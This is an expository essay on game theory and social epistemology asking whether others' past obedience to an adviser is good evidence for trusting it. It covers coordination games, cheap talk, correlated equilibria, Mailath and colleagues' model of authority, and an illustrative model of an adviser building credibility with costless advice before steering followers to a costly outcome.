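# Deferring to advisers because their past recommendations were followed

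## What it means to trust an adviser because others obeyed it

People often decide whether to take advice based on how many others followed the same adviser's earlier advice. An *adviser* here is anyone or anything that recommends an action without the power to enforce it, such as a friend, a doctor, a traffic light, or a computer program. A *follower* is a person or program that receives the recommendation and decides whether to act on it. An adviser may have a *target outcome*, a result its advice is meant to produce whether or not that result is best for the followers.

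*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) describes a man named John whose friends always accept his restaurant suggestions. His friends may rank the restaurants differently, but each wants to eat where the others eat and expects them to go where John says. When he proposes a certain Italian restaurant, they all go, and they would have gone to a French one if he had named that instead. A newcomer who knows this history can conclude that the others will go to the next restaurant John suggests, but not that the food will be good or that anyone except John likes it.

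Suppose a doctor's patients always take what she prescribes. A new patient gains nothing from others taking the same pills, because the medicine will work or fail for him whatever they do. Their obedience is evidence that the medicine works only if they could tell good prescriptions from bad ones and would have refused the bad ones.

### The compliance rule and its alternatives

An adviser's *compliance record* is how many people obeyed each of its past recommendations. A follower uses the *compliance rule* if she trusts the adviser based on that record alone, so the more people obeyed before, the readier she is to obey now. Someone who treats past obedience as one clue among several is more careful and is not using the compliance rule.

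She could instead judge the adviser by its *accuracy record*, the history of whether its past recommendations turned out right, or by how the people who obeyed it fared. Accuracy and good results usually go together, but a broker may be right that a share will rise while his fees take everything his clients gain. She could also ask what the adviser stands to gain if she does as it says.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record of being right. He thinks the past record may be the best of these. Interests are often easier to find out, and they can matter a good deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies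 with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. His list does not include whether people obeyed the expert. The closest item is the agreement of other experts, which he accepts as evidence only under a condition that blind obedience does not meet.

### Four ideas from game theory

Game theory explains why the compliance rule makes sense for John's friends but not for the doctor's patients. In game theory, a game consists of a set of people, the choices each can make, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices.

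In a *coordination game*, each person does better by acting as the others do. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to dine together but leave work in separate cars. The table below shows their payoffs for two of the places they could go, one good and one poor, with Susan's payoff first in each cell.

| | Roberto: good eatery | Roberto: station diner |
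|---|---|---|
| Susan: good eatery | 3, 3 | 0, −2 |
| Susan: station diner | −2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Susan expects Roberto at the diner, she gets 1 by joining him and 0 by going to the better place alone. So anyone who can make each of them expect the other at the diner can get them both to go there. Farrell and Rabin predict that Susan will name a good place because she shares in the payoff, but an outside adviser who owned the diner would not have that reason to name a good place.

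A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The dinner game has two equilibria in which both people make a definite choice: both go to the good eatery, or both go to the diner. The second is an equilibrium even though it is worse for both of them. In another of Farrell and Rabin's games, Susan and Roberto choose how hard to work on a joint project.

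| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

The only equilibrium is low effort from both, although both would be better off if both worked hard. A good compliance record doesn't help an adviser who recommends hard work here, because even if Susan is certain that Roberto will obey, she gets 8 by slacking and 7 by working. Expecting others to obey gives her a reason to obey only if the recommended action is her best reply to theirs.

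*Cheap talk* means statements that bind nobody and don't in themselves change the speaker's payoff. John's proposal is cheap talk, and so is the doctor's advice as long as the patient is free to ignore it. Whether a listener can learn facts from such talk depends on what the speaker wants. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a firm, Rayco, must give Sally one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. The table lists Sally's payoff first, and its two bottom rows are alternative versions of the story.

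| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally has high ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally has low ability and would hate the demanding job | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Sally has low ability and wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally would hate the demanding job when her ability is low, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. If she would want the job anyway, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and does best to offer the undemanding job. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course notes *Lecture 4*, gives the general result that no equilibrium has informative talk when the speaker always wants the same action from the listener. This applies to an adviser who wants one target outcome whatever the facts, so followers who understand its aims can learn nothing about the facts from its advice. The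 diner owner could still send Susan and Roberto to his own tables, though, because they only need him to name a place to meet, and any place will do.

A *correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of recommendations that each person does best to obey if the others obey. The standard example is a traffic light. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) studies a game that can represent two drivers meeting at a crossing.

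| | Driver 2: go | Driver 2: stop |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: go | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Driver 1: stop | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

Without a light, there is a Nash equilibrium in which each driver independently goes with probability two-fifths and gets 5.4 on average. Suppose instead that a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. A driver who sees red knows the other sees green, and so gets 3 by stopping and 0 by going. A driver who sees green gets 9 by going and 7 by stopping. Each does best to obey if the other does, and each then averages 6. A Nash equilibrium is the special case of a correlated equilibrium in which the drivers' choices are independent.

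A bad light can pass the same test. Suppose that the light shows green to both drivers one time in five, and otherwise green to one and red to the other. A driver who sees green now has a one-in-three chance of meeting another driver who also sees green. Going pays 9 × 2/3 = 6 on average; stopping pays 3 × 1/3 + 7 × 2/3, or about 5.7. So she should still go, and on red she should still stop. If everyone obeys, the light has a perfect compliance record, and each driver averages 4.8, less than with no light at all. (Duffy and Feltovich found that people playing for real followed this pattern less often than the better ones.)

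### Two questions that the rule runs together

A follower who uses the compliance rule gives the same answer to "Will others do what this adviser says?" and "Is this adviser right?"

Past obedience is directly relevant to whether others will obey again. Wilson and Rhodes (1997), in *Leadership and Credibility in N-Person Coordination Games*, start from the common assumption that leaders serve as focal points in coordination problems. A focal point is an option that people pick because each expects the others to pick it. An adviser whom everyone has always followed is an obvious candidate. Mailath and colleagues call the ability to influence what others do by what one says authority, and it requires only that people expect one another to follow.

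Whether the adviser is right is another matter, and Goldman shows why with the case of a guru and his slavish followers. Suppose that the guru asserts some claim and a disciple agrees. The disciple's agreement adds evidence for the claim only if

P(disciple agrees | guru asserts it, and it is true) > P(disciple agrees | guru asserts it, and it is false).

By Bayes' rule, a listener who has already taken the guru's own opinion into account should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the probability that a disciple would agree if it were true, divided by the probability that he would agree if it were false. This ratio is 1 for a disciple who always agrees, so his agreement leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of a disciple who agrees 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong, and a thousand such disciples add nothing either. If he agreed with 80% of true claims and 40%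 of false ones, his agreement would double the odds. Goldman is writing about belief, but the argument also applies to obedience. Patients' obedience is evidence that a doctor's prescriptions are good only if they obey good prescriptions more often than bad ones, and a high rate of obedience does not show that they do.

Many real decisions raise both questions at once. Cooper, Hamman and Weber, in *Fool Me Once*, study a joint venture in which each person's investment is worth more if the others invest too. The return is uncertain, and only the adviser, whom they call the leader, has private information about it. The leader also often gains more from investment than the followers do. They define "social credibility" as a leader's ability to convince followers both that conditions are favourable and that others will follow the advice. A follower may reasonably infer from past obedience that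 the others will invest, but she would be wrong to treat that history as evidence that the investment is good.

### Why people might use the rule anyway

People can usually see at once whether others followed a recommendation, such as whether the group went to the restaurant. But the results may come late, as in Goldman's example of someone who predicts in 2000 that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Any passer-by can check that prediction on the day, but hardly anyone can check it before then. Results may also be private, as when a patient knows whether he recovered but not how the doctor's other patients did. There are also results that nobody ever sees, such as how the evening would have gone at the restaurant that John did not name.

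Even where an accuracy record exists, the person who needs it may be unable to get it. Goldman points out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Published guides to choosing an expert do little to help. *How To Pick A Quack*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, compared guides for 18 types of expert and found that only 7.8% of the guides mentioned any of the leading clues that depend directly on outcomes. Respondents to the blogger's polls put the most weight on track records. These data are informal, and the blogger doubts that the respondents are representative, but a gap between what people want to know and what the guides tell them is at least plausible.

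Following John also partly produces the good result that seems to justify following him. When everyone goes to the restaurant he picks, everyone has company for dinner, and the evening is better than if they had split up. This makes it hard for people in the group to tell whether John is good at choosing restaurants or is just someone people happen to follow.

### What counts as manipulation

From here on, an adviser *manipulates* its followers when it leads them to its target outcome and they would reject that outcome if they judged the adviser by its results or knew its aims.

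In Mailath and colleagues' restaurant problem, each of three friends gets 3 if all meet at his favourite restaurant, 2 at his second choice, 1 at his least favourite, and 0 if they fail to meet. Suppose that John likes the Bulgarian restaurant best and the Catalan one second, while the other two like the Catalan best and the Bulgarian least. If John names the Bulgarian every week, he gets 3 and they get 1 each. At the Catalan, he would get 2 and they would get 3 each. They still obey him, because 1 is better than 0. If they trust John only because the group has always followed him, and would switch to the Catalan once they compared their evenings or learned what he wanted, he has manipulated them. He can do this without lying, because "let's eat at the Bulgarian" is neither true nor false.

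"They" means the followers as a group. This matters because a friend who sees through John is still better off going to the Bulgarian restaurant as long as the other friend goes. The test is therefore what the followers would choose if they all knew and could decide jointly. By that test, the bad traffic light is a case of manipulation if whoever set it wanted the collisions, as a car repair garage might, even though each driver is individually right to obey it.

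Ordinary persuasion passes the test. Suppose a doctor owns shares in a drug company, tells her patient so, and shows him good trial results. She may want very much for him to take the drug. If he would still take it knowing all this, and does well on it, she has achieved the outcome she wanted without manipulating him. A doctor who recommends a useless drug because she believes it works has made a mistake, which may do as much harm as manipulation, but she wants the patient to recover, and he would hardly reject that outcome.

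Useful coordination also passes this test, even when the adviser prefers one of the options. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple, Pat and Chris, who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. If they go together, the one who chose the event receives 2 points and the other receives 1, but both receive 0 if they go to different places. Arguing can use up much of what they would gain by agreeing. If Chris knows that Pat prefers the opera and still lets Pat decide, Chris knowingly gives up the chance of 2 points to be sure of 1.

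## Theory: when obedience is a good reason to obey

Mailath and colleagues argue that laws work much like John's dinner suggestions. Passing a law does not change what anyone can physically do. A tax law works because taxpayers, judges and jailers each expect the others to act on it, and if they all behaved that way without the law, none of them would gain by acting differently. For many years Connecticut had a law against contraceptives, yet shops sold them openly and no official intervened. In California, people kept applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory and that law had lapsed. In both places, a newcomer would have learned more about how to behave from watching people than from reading the statutes. Mailath and colleagues finished a first version of the paper in 1998 and published it in a journal in 2017.

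### A definition of authority

In their model, each of N people privately observes something, such as his own mood, and then sends a message that everyone hears. Then they all choose what to do at the same time. Write sᵢ for what person i observes, mᵢ for his message and aᵢ for his action. A rule αᵢ gives person i's action for every mood he might be in and every set of messages he might hear. Person k has authority over a set of outcomes A* if, for every outcome a in A*, he has a message mₖ* such that

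αᵢ(sᵢ, (mₖ*, m₋ₖ)) = aᵢ

for every person i, whatever the moods and whatever messages m₋ₖ the others send. In words, k can bring about any outcome in the set by saying the right thing, and nothing the others say or feel will stop it.

Suppose three friends can eat at a Bulgarian, a Catalan or a Dutch restaurant (B, C or D), and all always go where friend 1 proposes. Friend 1 then has authority over the set {BBB, CCC, DDD}. He can't send the three of them to different restaurants, so he lacks what Mailath and colleagues call absolute authority, which covers every combination of actions. Groups can have authority too. If all three friends go wherever a majority proposes, any two who agree can decide for everyone.

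This definition does not involve payoffs, so a person can have authority over people who hate what he tells them to do. Mailath and colleagues give the example of a frail Mafia don who orders a flunky to murder an informer. The flunky would rather not do it, but he expects other members to murder him if he refuses.

Authority also requires more than a good compliance record. Suppose that friend 3 sometimes craves Bulgarian food and then goes to the Bulgarian restaurant whatever friend 1 says. On those nights friend 1 has no authority over where the group meets. But if he proposed the Bulgarian restaurant on each of those nights, the record would show perfect obedience. A compliance record covers only the recommendations that an adviser made, and people count as obedient even if they would have done the same thing anyway. So past obedience is better evidence of authority when the adviser has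 often asked for things that people did not already want.

### Why anyone can have it

In the restaurant problem, everyone going to the Bulgarian is a Nash equilibrium whatever moods the friends are in, because anyone who goes elsewhere gets 0. The same is true of the Catalan and the Dutch. Mailath and colleagues call such an outcome a state-independent Nash equilibrium. In symbols, a* is one if

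uᵢ(a*, s) ≥ uᵢ((aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ), s)

for every person i, every alternative action aᵢ and every combination of moods s, where uᵢ is person i's payoff and a*₋ᵢ is what the others do under a*.

They show that if every outcome in A* is of this kind, any person or group can have authority over A*. Suppose, for example, that all three friends expect one another to go wherever friend 2 proposes. Each friend does best to go to whichever restaurant he names if the others do, so the expectation proves correct. The same argument works for friend 1, friend 3, or a majority.

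The payoffs therefore don't determine whom people will obey, although whom they obey may greatly affect what they get. When John's friends obey him and go to the Bulgarian, the three get 5 points between them. If they obeyed either of the others, they would go to the Catalan and get 8. Both arrangements are equilibria, and the higher total doesn't by itself make the second more likely. The friends may have started to follow John because he spoke first one evening, and they now have no individual reason to stop.

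Some differences between people do limit who can have authority. If everyone wants the same thing and one person knows more than the rest, it can be an equilibrium to follow that person's suggestions but not anyone else's. Stubbornness can have a similar effect. A friend who refuses to eat anywhere except the restaurant he suggests may have authority over a group that cares mainly about staying together, and nobody else can have it while he keeps refusing. Likewise, an adviser's unshakeable preference for one outcome can itself be a reason for others to go along with it.

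### Why the compliance record is real evidence here

Since many people could have authority, a follower needs to find out who does, and past obedience can tell her. Suppose that three friends get their restaurant suggestions from a hotel concierge who does not eat with them. One of them, Ana, hears him name her least favourite place, where meeting the others is worth 1 to her, against 3 at her favourite. Let p be her estimate of the chance that both of the others will go there. If she obeys, she expects p × 1. If she goes to her favourite instead, she gets 3 only if both of the others ignore the concierge and also choose that restaurant, which has a chance of at most 1 − p. So she should certainly obey if

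p ≥ 3(1 − p), that is, if p is at least 3/4.

She may do well to obey at a much lower p, because friends who ignore the concierge could easily end up somewhere else.

Ana can naturally use the compliance record to estimate p, the chance that the other two will both obey. If she starts by treating every frequency with which both obey as equally likely, and both then obey on each of n evenings, she should estimate p as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After two evenings, this is already 3/4.

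The evidence is stronger if everyone has seen the record. Each friend's choice depends on what she expects the others to do, which depends on what they expect her to do. If only Ana knows that people have always obeyed the concierge, her friends have less reason to expect her to obey, and so less reason to obey themselves. If the record is public, each friend can infer that the others also expect everyone to obey.

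The record is also useful only for similar choices. People who always took the concierge's restaurant recommendations might not take his advice to make a bad investment, and if they did, Ana would gain nothing by joining them.

### How authority can change hands

Mailath and colleagues give a simple model of how one person gains authority and another loses it, with three people and two actions. Everyone gets 0 if the three don't all choose the same action, 1 if they all choose the worse one, and 2 if they all choose the better one. The better action changes at random from round to round. Each person i gets a private hint about which action is better, and the hint is right with probability qᵢ > 1/2. All three announce their hints honestly.

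At any time the group is in one of four states. Either the majority has authority, or person 1, 2 or 3 does. The state changes as follows.

| Who has authority | What all three do | When authority moves |
|---|---|---|
| The majority | Choose the action that most of them announced | To a lone dissenter, if the dissenter turns out to have been right |
| Person 1, 2 or 3 | Choose the action that this person announced | Back to the majority, if the other two both announced the other action and turn out to have been right |

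Authority never passes directly from one individual to another. For the long-run shares to be stable, it must therefore move from the majority to person 1 as often as it moves back:

(share of majority) × q₁(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) = (share of person 1) × (1 − q₁)q₂q₃.

Let rᵢ = qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ) be the odds that person i's hint is right. Solving the equations for all three people gives long-run shares of time in proportion to

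r₁r₂r₃ for the majority, and r₁², r₂² and r₃² for the three individuals.

Better-informed people have authority more often, but the process never settles on the best arrangement. If each of the three hints is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, so the group should always follow the majority. In the long run it does so in only 43.75% of rounds. In the rest it follows one person, for about seven rounds at a stretch, and overall it picks the better action about 74% of the time. The group can also fail to follow one person when it should. If the hints are right 80%, 60% and 60% of the time, the best-informed person is right more often than the majority (80% against 74.4%), but he has authority only 54% of the time.

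In this model, authority shifts according to accuracy. After each round, the three compare the action they took with the advice they rejected, and they switch authority if the rejected advice was better. The compliance record would not help them decide, because all three obey in every round, whoever has authority and however bad the result. Under the compliance rule, whoever had authority first would keep it forever.

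The formula also roughly shows how an accuracy record would restrain an adviser with a target outcome. Suppose that person 1 ignores his hints and always announces the same action, that each action is equally likely to be the better one, and that the other two remain honest and right 70% of the time. Person 1 is then right half the time, so r₁ = 1, and his long-run share of authority is about 6%, compared with almost 19% if he were honest and as well informed as the others. He still has a vote when the majority decides. The calculation also assumes that everyone can see after each round which action was better, and without that information the others have no way to catch him.

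### A court that fears disobedience

A compliance record can still restrain an adviser who wants people to go on obeying. Mailath and colleagues show this with a court that sets speed limits. A driver's payoff depends on x, the share of drivers who keep to the limit:

- keeping to the limit pays (A + 1)x,
- speeding pays (A + 1)x + 1 − 2x.

The term (A + 1)x is the benefit of safer roads, which everyone gets. A driver who speeds also gains 1 by avoiding the inconvenience of driving slowly, but expects to lose 2x, because the police catch a speeder more easily when few others speed. With A = 5, the payoffs are as follows.

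| Share keeping to the limit | Payoff from keeping to it | Payoff from speeding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |

Whatever the value of A, keeping to the limit is better than speeding only if more than half of the other drivers also keep to it. If all drivers have these payoffs, there are two equilibria in which everyone acts alike, one where all speed and one where none do.

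Now suppose some drivers are reckless. They gain 3 by avoiding the inconvenience, so they speed whatever anyone else does. The rest, whom Mailath and colleagues call prudent, have the payoffs in the table. Two-thirds of drivers are prudent in the good state, which has probability 1/4, and only one-third are in the bad state. Drivers know their own type but not the state.

Without a court, everyone speeds. A driver who finds that he is prudent has some evidence that the state is good, and Bayes' rule raises its probability for him from 1/4 to 2/5. Even if all prudent drivers kept to the limit, he would expect the share of careful drivers to be

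2/5 × 2/3 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.

This is just under half, so he would gain 1/15 on average by speeding. Every prudent driver reasons the same way, so safe driving breaks down.

A court that can see the state makes everyone better off by announcing a speed limit only when the state is good. Prudent drivers who hear the announcement know that two-thirds of drivers are prudent, so they can safely obey. But because the court wants to help the prudent drivers, it may be tempted to announce a limit in the bad state too. If all prudent drivers obeyed in the bad state, each would get 2 when A = 5, compared with 1 if everyone sped. They would be better off as a group for any A above 2, although each would later wish he had sped.

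The drivers' response to past disobedience removes this temptation. If more than half of drivers ever ignore an announced limit, the prudent drivers never obey the court again. An announcement in the bad state has exactly this effect, because the two-thirds who are reckless will ignore it. Mailath and colleagues set the payoff when everyone speeds at 0 and compare what the court gains and loses:

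1. By overreaching in the bad state, the court gains (1/3)(A + 1) at once, because a third of drivers obey.
2. With its authority intact, it would get (2/3)(A + 1) in each good round, and a quarter of rounds are good. By losing its authority it therefore loses (1/4)(2/3)(A + 1) = (1/6)(A + 1) on average in every later round.
3. Let δ be the court's discount factor, which means that a payoff one round from now counts δ times as much as a payoff today. The later losses then add up to (1/6)(A + 1) × δ/(1 − δ).
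4. These losses are at least as large as the gain if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

A court that cares this much about the future will hold back. (The payoff when everyone speeds should really be 1, as in the table. With that figure and A above 2, the threshold becomes (4A − 8)/(6A − 9), which is always below 2/3 and is about 0.57 when A = 5. So the conclusion stands, and a slightly less patient court would also hold back.)

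The prudent drivers need this threat. If they always forgave the court, a court with A above 2 would announce a limit in both states. The drivers would then learn nothing about the state from the announcement, and they would go back to speeding. They can also carry out the threat without knowing whether any particular limit was wise, because they only have to see how many people ignored it. This advantage may be the best reason to use the compliance rule.

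However, the threat deters advice that people would disobey, whether or not that advice would harm them. In the bad state, the court gives up a limit that would have left both prudent and reckless drivers better off. The threat also fails to deter harmful advice that people would obey, such as a needlessly low limit on an empty road where all drivers are prudent and safe driving is worth little (A = −1/2). Each driver gets 1 if everyone speeds and only 1/2 if everyone obeys, but a driver who speeds alone gets −1/2 because the police are almost sure to catch him. So everyone obeys, the court's compliance record stays perfect, and the drivers never carry out their threat. A court that wanted such a limit for its own reasons, perhaps for the fines, could keep it forever, however much it cared about the future.

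An adviser may also have less to lose than this court does. Let g be the adviser's immediate gain from advice that destroys its authority, and v the value of that authority to it in each later round. By the same calculation, the adviser holds back only if δ ≥ g/(g + v). For the court, g is twice v, so δ must be at least 2/3. If one target outcome were worth ten rounds of authority, δ would have to be at least 10/11. An adviser that wanted nothing after reaching its target would have no reason to hold back.

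Mailath and colleagues suggest that the US Supreme Court faced a similar choice over the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. If the court had declared the internment unconstitutional, the government might well have ignored the ruling, and the court would have lost authority. It could protect that authority by making what they call a dubious decision. On this account, the court's concern for its compliance record helped keep innocent people imprisoned.

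Mailath presented a later project on this conflict at a November 2020 seminar, which the Toulouse School of Economics lists as *Sources of Authority* (2020). The abstract, in the University of Nottingham's *Sources of authority*, describes a trade-off that someone building or keeping a reputation for authority faces between making good recommendations and making ones that people follow. The abstract does not explain how the trade-off is resolved, and no paper of that title appears in Postlewaite's *Recent (and not so recent) Working Papers*, which runs to 2024. In the speed-limit example, at least, a sufficiently patient court gives up the good recommendation.

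### Authority that costs something

John doesn't have to give his friends anything for obeying him, since they obey only in order to be together. Al-Najjar (2001) argues in *A Reputational Model of Authority* that a ruler or employer has to give subordinates benefits that they would be afraid to lose. The subordinates could force him to give in if enough of them challenged him, but with those benefits at stake, each would rather leave the risk to the others. Challenges are therefore rare, which makes a reputation for resisting them worth defending.

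Al-Najjar and Forman (1999), in *Reciprocity and the Costs of Authority Relationships*, present a related model in which an employer pays each of N workers a reward and takes it back from anyone who challenges him. Each worker produces a surplus S for him, and punishing one challenger costs him g, which is more than S. If he is free to change his mind about punishing challengers, he gives in once their number reaches NS/g. With ten workers, S = 6 and g = 10, it takes six challengers. If he gives in, he has to give in to everyone, so a worker who kept quiet shares in the gains without having risked her reward. A larger reward gives each worker more to lose and a stronger reason to leave the challenge to others. With no reward, workers would lose nothing by challenging him and could easily organise against him.

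This employer can punish people, so he is more than an adviser. His record of being obeyed is still useful to his workers, as John's is to his friends, because it helps each worker judge whether she would be challenging him alone. Unlike John, he has to keep paying for their obedience.

In *Simon says*, Rantakari (2025) studies two people who work together repeatedly without a contract. In one arrangement, one of them, the superior, assesses both people's tasks and tells the other what to do. The subordinate obeys only because the relationship is worth keeping. This can work well because the superior controls what the subordinate knows, which leaves the subordinate fewer chances to take advantage. But that control also tempts the superior to exploit the subordinate's ignorance.

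A leader can also earn a following by acting first at her own expense. Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, study a leader who knows more than her followers and whose action reveals part of what she knows. If she meets a condition they call credibility, rational followers follow her, and the group overcomes both the temptation to shirk and the difficulty of acting together. Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007), in *Leadership and Information*, stress that this works only because she does not reveal everything.

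To see how partial information can help, suppose that three partners can each work on a project at a cost of 3. Each partner's work gives each of the three the same benefit, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.6, 2 or 6. Only the leader knows which. If the benefit is 2, everyone should work, because each person's work is worth 6 to the group. But partners who knew the benefit was 2 would shirk, because each would get back only 2 of the 3 she spent. Now suppose that they see only whether the leader works. If she expects them to follow, she works when the benefit is 2 or 6, since even at 2 she gets 6 in total for a cost of 3. She doesn't work when it is 0 or 0.6, since even at 0.6 she would get only 1.8. Partners who see her working can expect an average benefit of 4 from their own work, which is more than it costs them, so they work too.

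Komai and Stegeman find that credibility is more likely to fail in a large organisation, and the same example suggests why. With ten partners, the leader would get 6 in total even when the benefit is 0.6, so she would work then too. The average benefit when she works would fall to about 2.9, below the cost, and the others would no longer have good reason to follow her. Komai and Stegeman propose choosing a leader whose own costs are high. If working cost her 7, she would again stay out at 0.6, and her partners could rely on her example. They also propose appointing several leaders.

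The leader convinces these followers because her choice requires a sacrifice and she shares in the result. An adviser who only talks sacrifices nothing, and even a leader who acts first may have different goals from her followers. *Leading the Ignorant* warns that followers who lack information may then join a project they would have avoided had they known the facts, and suggests the war in Iraq as a possible case. It concludes that when people's interests differ, the best leader may be an average member of the group.

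## Theory: how an adviser can steer followers to a chosen outcome

If followers trust an adviser more when its past advice was followed more often, it can start with advice that everyone is glad to take and save the advice it cares about until its record is good enough. It can do this even if it has no power beyond giving advice. The example below uses invented numbers and is not a published model.

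### Building credibility with free advice

A large group of identical followers, who could be people or simple learning programs, hears one adviser. In each round the adviser recommends an action, and each follower either obeys or goes her own way. Obeying pays 10x − d, where x is the share of the group that obeys and d is what the action costs each person who takes it. Going her own way pays 0. Followers know d but have to guess x. Their guess is the adviser's credibility, c, which here means the share of people they expect to obey. A follower therefore obeys if

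10c ≥ d.

After each round, everyone sees the share who obeyed, and c moves a quarter of the way towards it. This is a compliance rule because how well the followers did has no effect on c.

Suppose that c starts at 0.2 and that each follower loses 6 from the adviser's target outcome. The first row of the table shows what happens if the adviser recommends the target at once. The other rows show what happens if it first makes three recommendations that cause followers no loss.

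| Round | Cost of the advice | c before | Expected payoff from obeying | Followers' choice | Payoff to each | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target at once | 6 | 0.2 | −4 | Refuse | 0 | 0.15 |
| Free advice, round 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | Obey | 10 | 0.4 |
| Free advice, round 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | Obey | 10 | 0.55 |
| Free advice, round 3 | 0 | 0.55 | 5.5 | Obey | 10 | 0.6625 |
| Target, round 4 | 6 | 0.6625 | 0.625 | Obey | 4 | 0.747 |

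The patient adviser gets its target in the fourth round and can keep getting it, because each round of obedience raises c. Each follower now gets 4 instead of the 10 that another free recommendation would have given her. The followers would reject the target if they could choose together, so the adviser has manipulated them.

Asking too early does the adviser little lasting harm. After the refusal in the first row, three free recommendations bring c to 0.64, which is enough. Four would be enough even if c had fallen to 0.

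The followers use obedience to free advice to predict obedience to costly advice. This may seem foolish, but the prediction comes true because they all make it. Each expects about two-thirds of the group to accept the target, so each accepts it and the whole group obeys.

### How far the adviser can go

If followers obey n recommendations in a row, credibility rises from 0.2 to

cₙ = 1 − 0.8 × (3/4)ⁿ.

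A target that costs 9 therefore takes eight free recommendations, and one that costs 9.9 takes sixteen. But c can't be more than 1, so followers never obey advice that costs more than 10. (They don't obey advice that costs exactly 10 either, because c never quite reaches 1.)

The adviser can reach only Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody gains by refusing if everyone else complies. When everyone obeys, each follower gets 10 − d, and this is an equilibrium if d is below 10. The adviser can move the group from one equilibrium to another, but it couldn't get Susan and Roberto to work hard on their joint project.

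In the example, this limit keeps followers from doing worse than they would without an adviser, but only because refusing always yields 0. Suppose instead that other people's obedience hurts anyone who refuses, so that refusing yields −5x. A follower then obeys if 10c − d ≥ −5c, or 15c ≥ d. Five recommendations with d = 0 bring c to 0.81, and the followers will then accept a target with d = 12. Each of them gets −2, although all would have had 0 if nobody had obeyed. Anyone who refused alone would get −5. The needlessly low speed limit on an empty road works in the same way.

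Followers also need to know the cost before they act. If an action costs 14 but appears to cost 6, they will accept it once c reaches 0.6, and each will lose 4.

The result also depends on the followers being identical. If a fifth of the group never obeys, c can't rise above 0.8, and the limit falls from 10 to 8. Differences in cost can matter even more. Suppose the target costs 6 on average, but individual costs are spread evenly between 4 and 8. The share who obey is then (10c − 4)/4 as long as c is between 0.4 and 0.8, which exceeds c only if c is above two-thirds. Three free recommendations leave c just below that, so if the adviser then asks for the target repeatedly, fewer people obey each time. After four free recommendations, more people obey each time until everyone does.

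If the costs run from 2 to 10, the share who obey is (10c − 2)/8, which is smaller than c whenever c is below 1. Complete obedience is still an equilibrium, but even slight doubt makes obedience start to fall. The adviser can keep most of its followers only by also making recommendations that cost nothing to follow. One of these for every four recommendations of the target is enough to stop c from falling.

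A similar limit appears in a model of social norms by Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*. Each person in it deals with one person from the generation before and one from the generation after, and makes a single choice, High or Low, for both encounters. High is the cooperative choice. Two people who both choose High get β each, someone who chooses High against Low loses α, and choosing Low pays 0. A person does best to choose High if the chance that the others do so, averaged over the two encounters, is at least

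α/(α + β).

The target in the worked example yields 4 if everyone else obeys and −6 if nobody else does, so this threshold is 0.6, or d/10. The model also includes a few people who always choose Low. If they make up a tenth of the population and people care equally about both encounters, nobody chooses High by calculation once the threshold is above 0.95. In the worked example, this lowers the maximum cost from 10 to 9.5.

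Some people in this model are prominent, meaning that all later generations see what they did. A prominent person can overturn a norm of Low by choosing High, as long as High is not too risky. The next generation sees his choice and knows that all later generations will see it too. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African rugby team's jersey when he presented the team with the World Cup in 1995, although the team had long been a symbol of apartheid. This kind of influence comes from one visible act and does not require that people have obeyed the person before.

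However, cooperation declines in the generations after a prominent High unless High is fairly safe. Each person gets only an imperfect signal of what the previous one did, so confidence falls with each generation further from the shared memory. The adviser in the worked example avoids this problem because everyone sees the result of every round. If followers could see only part of its compliance record, it would probably have to keep renewing their trust.

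This model has only two norms, and everyone is better off under High, so a leader who brings it about benefits the group. The target in the worked example is also better than no coordination, and is harmful only because the same adviser could have recommended something better. A norm that benefits those who share it may also harm everyone else. In one application that Acemoglu and Jackson discuss, a policeman's "cooperative" choice is to take bribes, which is worth the risk only if his partner takes them too.

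### Followers who don't count free advice

Followers might protect themselves by taking free advice without letting it raise their trust. The adviser can get around this by attaching a cost to its early advice. At c = 0.2, followers will accept a cost of 2, and their obedience raises c to 0.4. They will then accept a cost of 4, which raises c to 0.55, and then a cost of 5.5, which raises it to 0.6625. After that they accept the target. The adviser needs as many rounds as before, but the followers are worse off because they get 8, 6 and 4.5 in the early rounds instead of 10 each time.

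A stricter rule would stop the adviser. If followers counted only obedience to advice that required a sacrifice of more than 2, the adviser could never build a record of being obeyed, since nobody obeys such advice when c is 0.2. But this rule would also block an honest adviser whose recommendation required a sacrifice of 3 and would give everyone 7.

A follower who acts alone does worse by refusing the free advice altogether, even if she can see exactly what the adviser is planning. She gives up 10 in each round, and in a large group her refusal has almost no effect on c.

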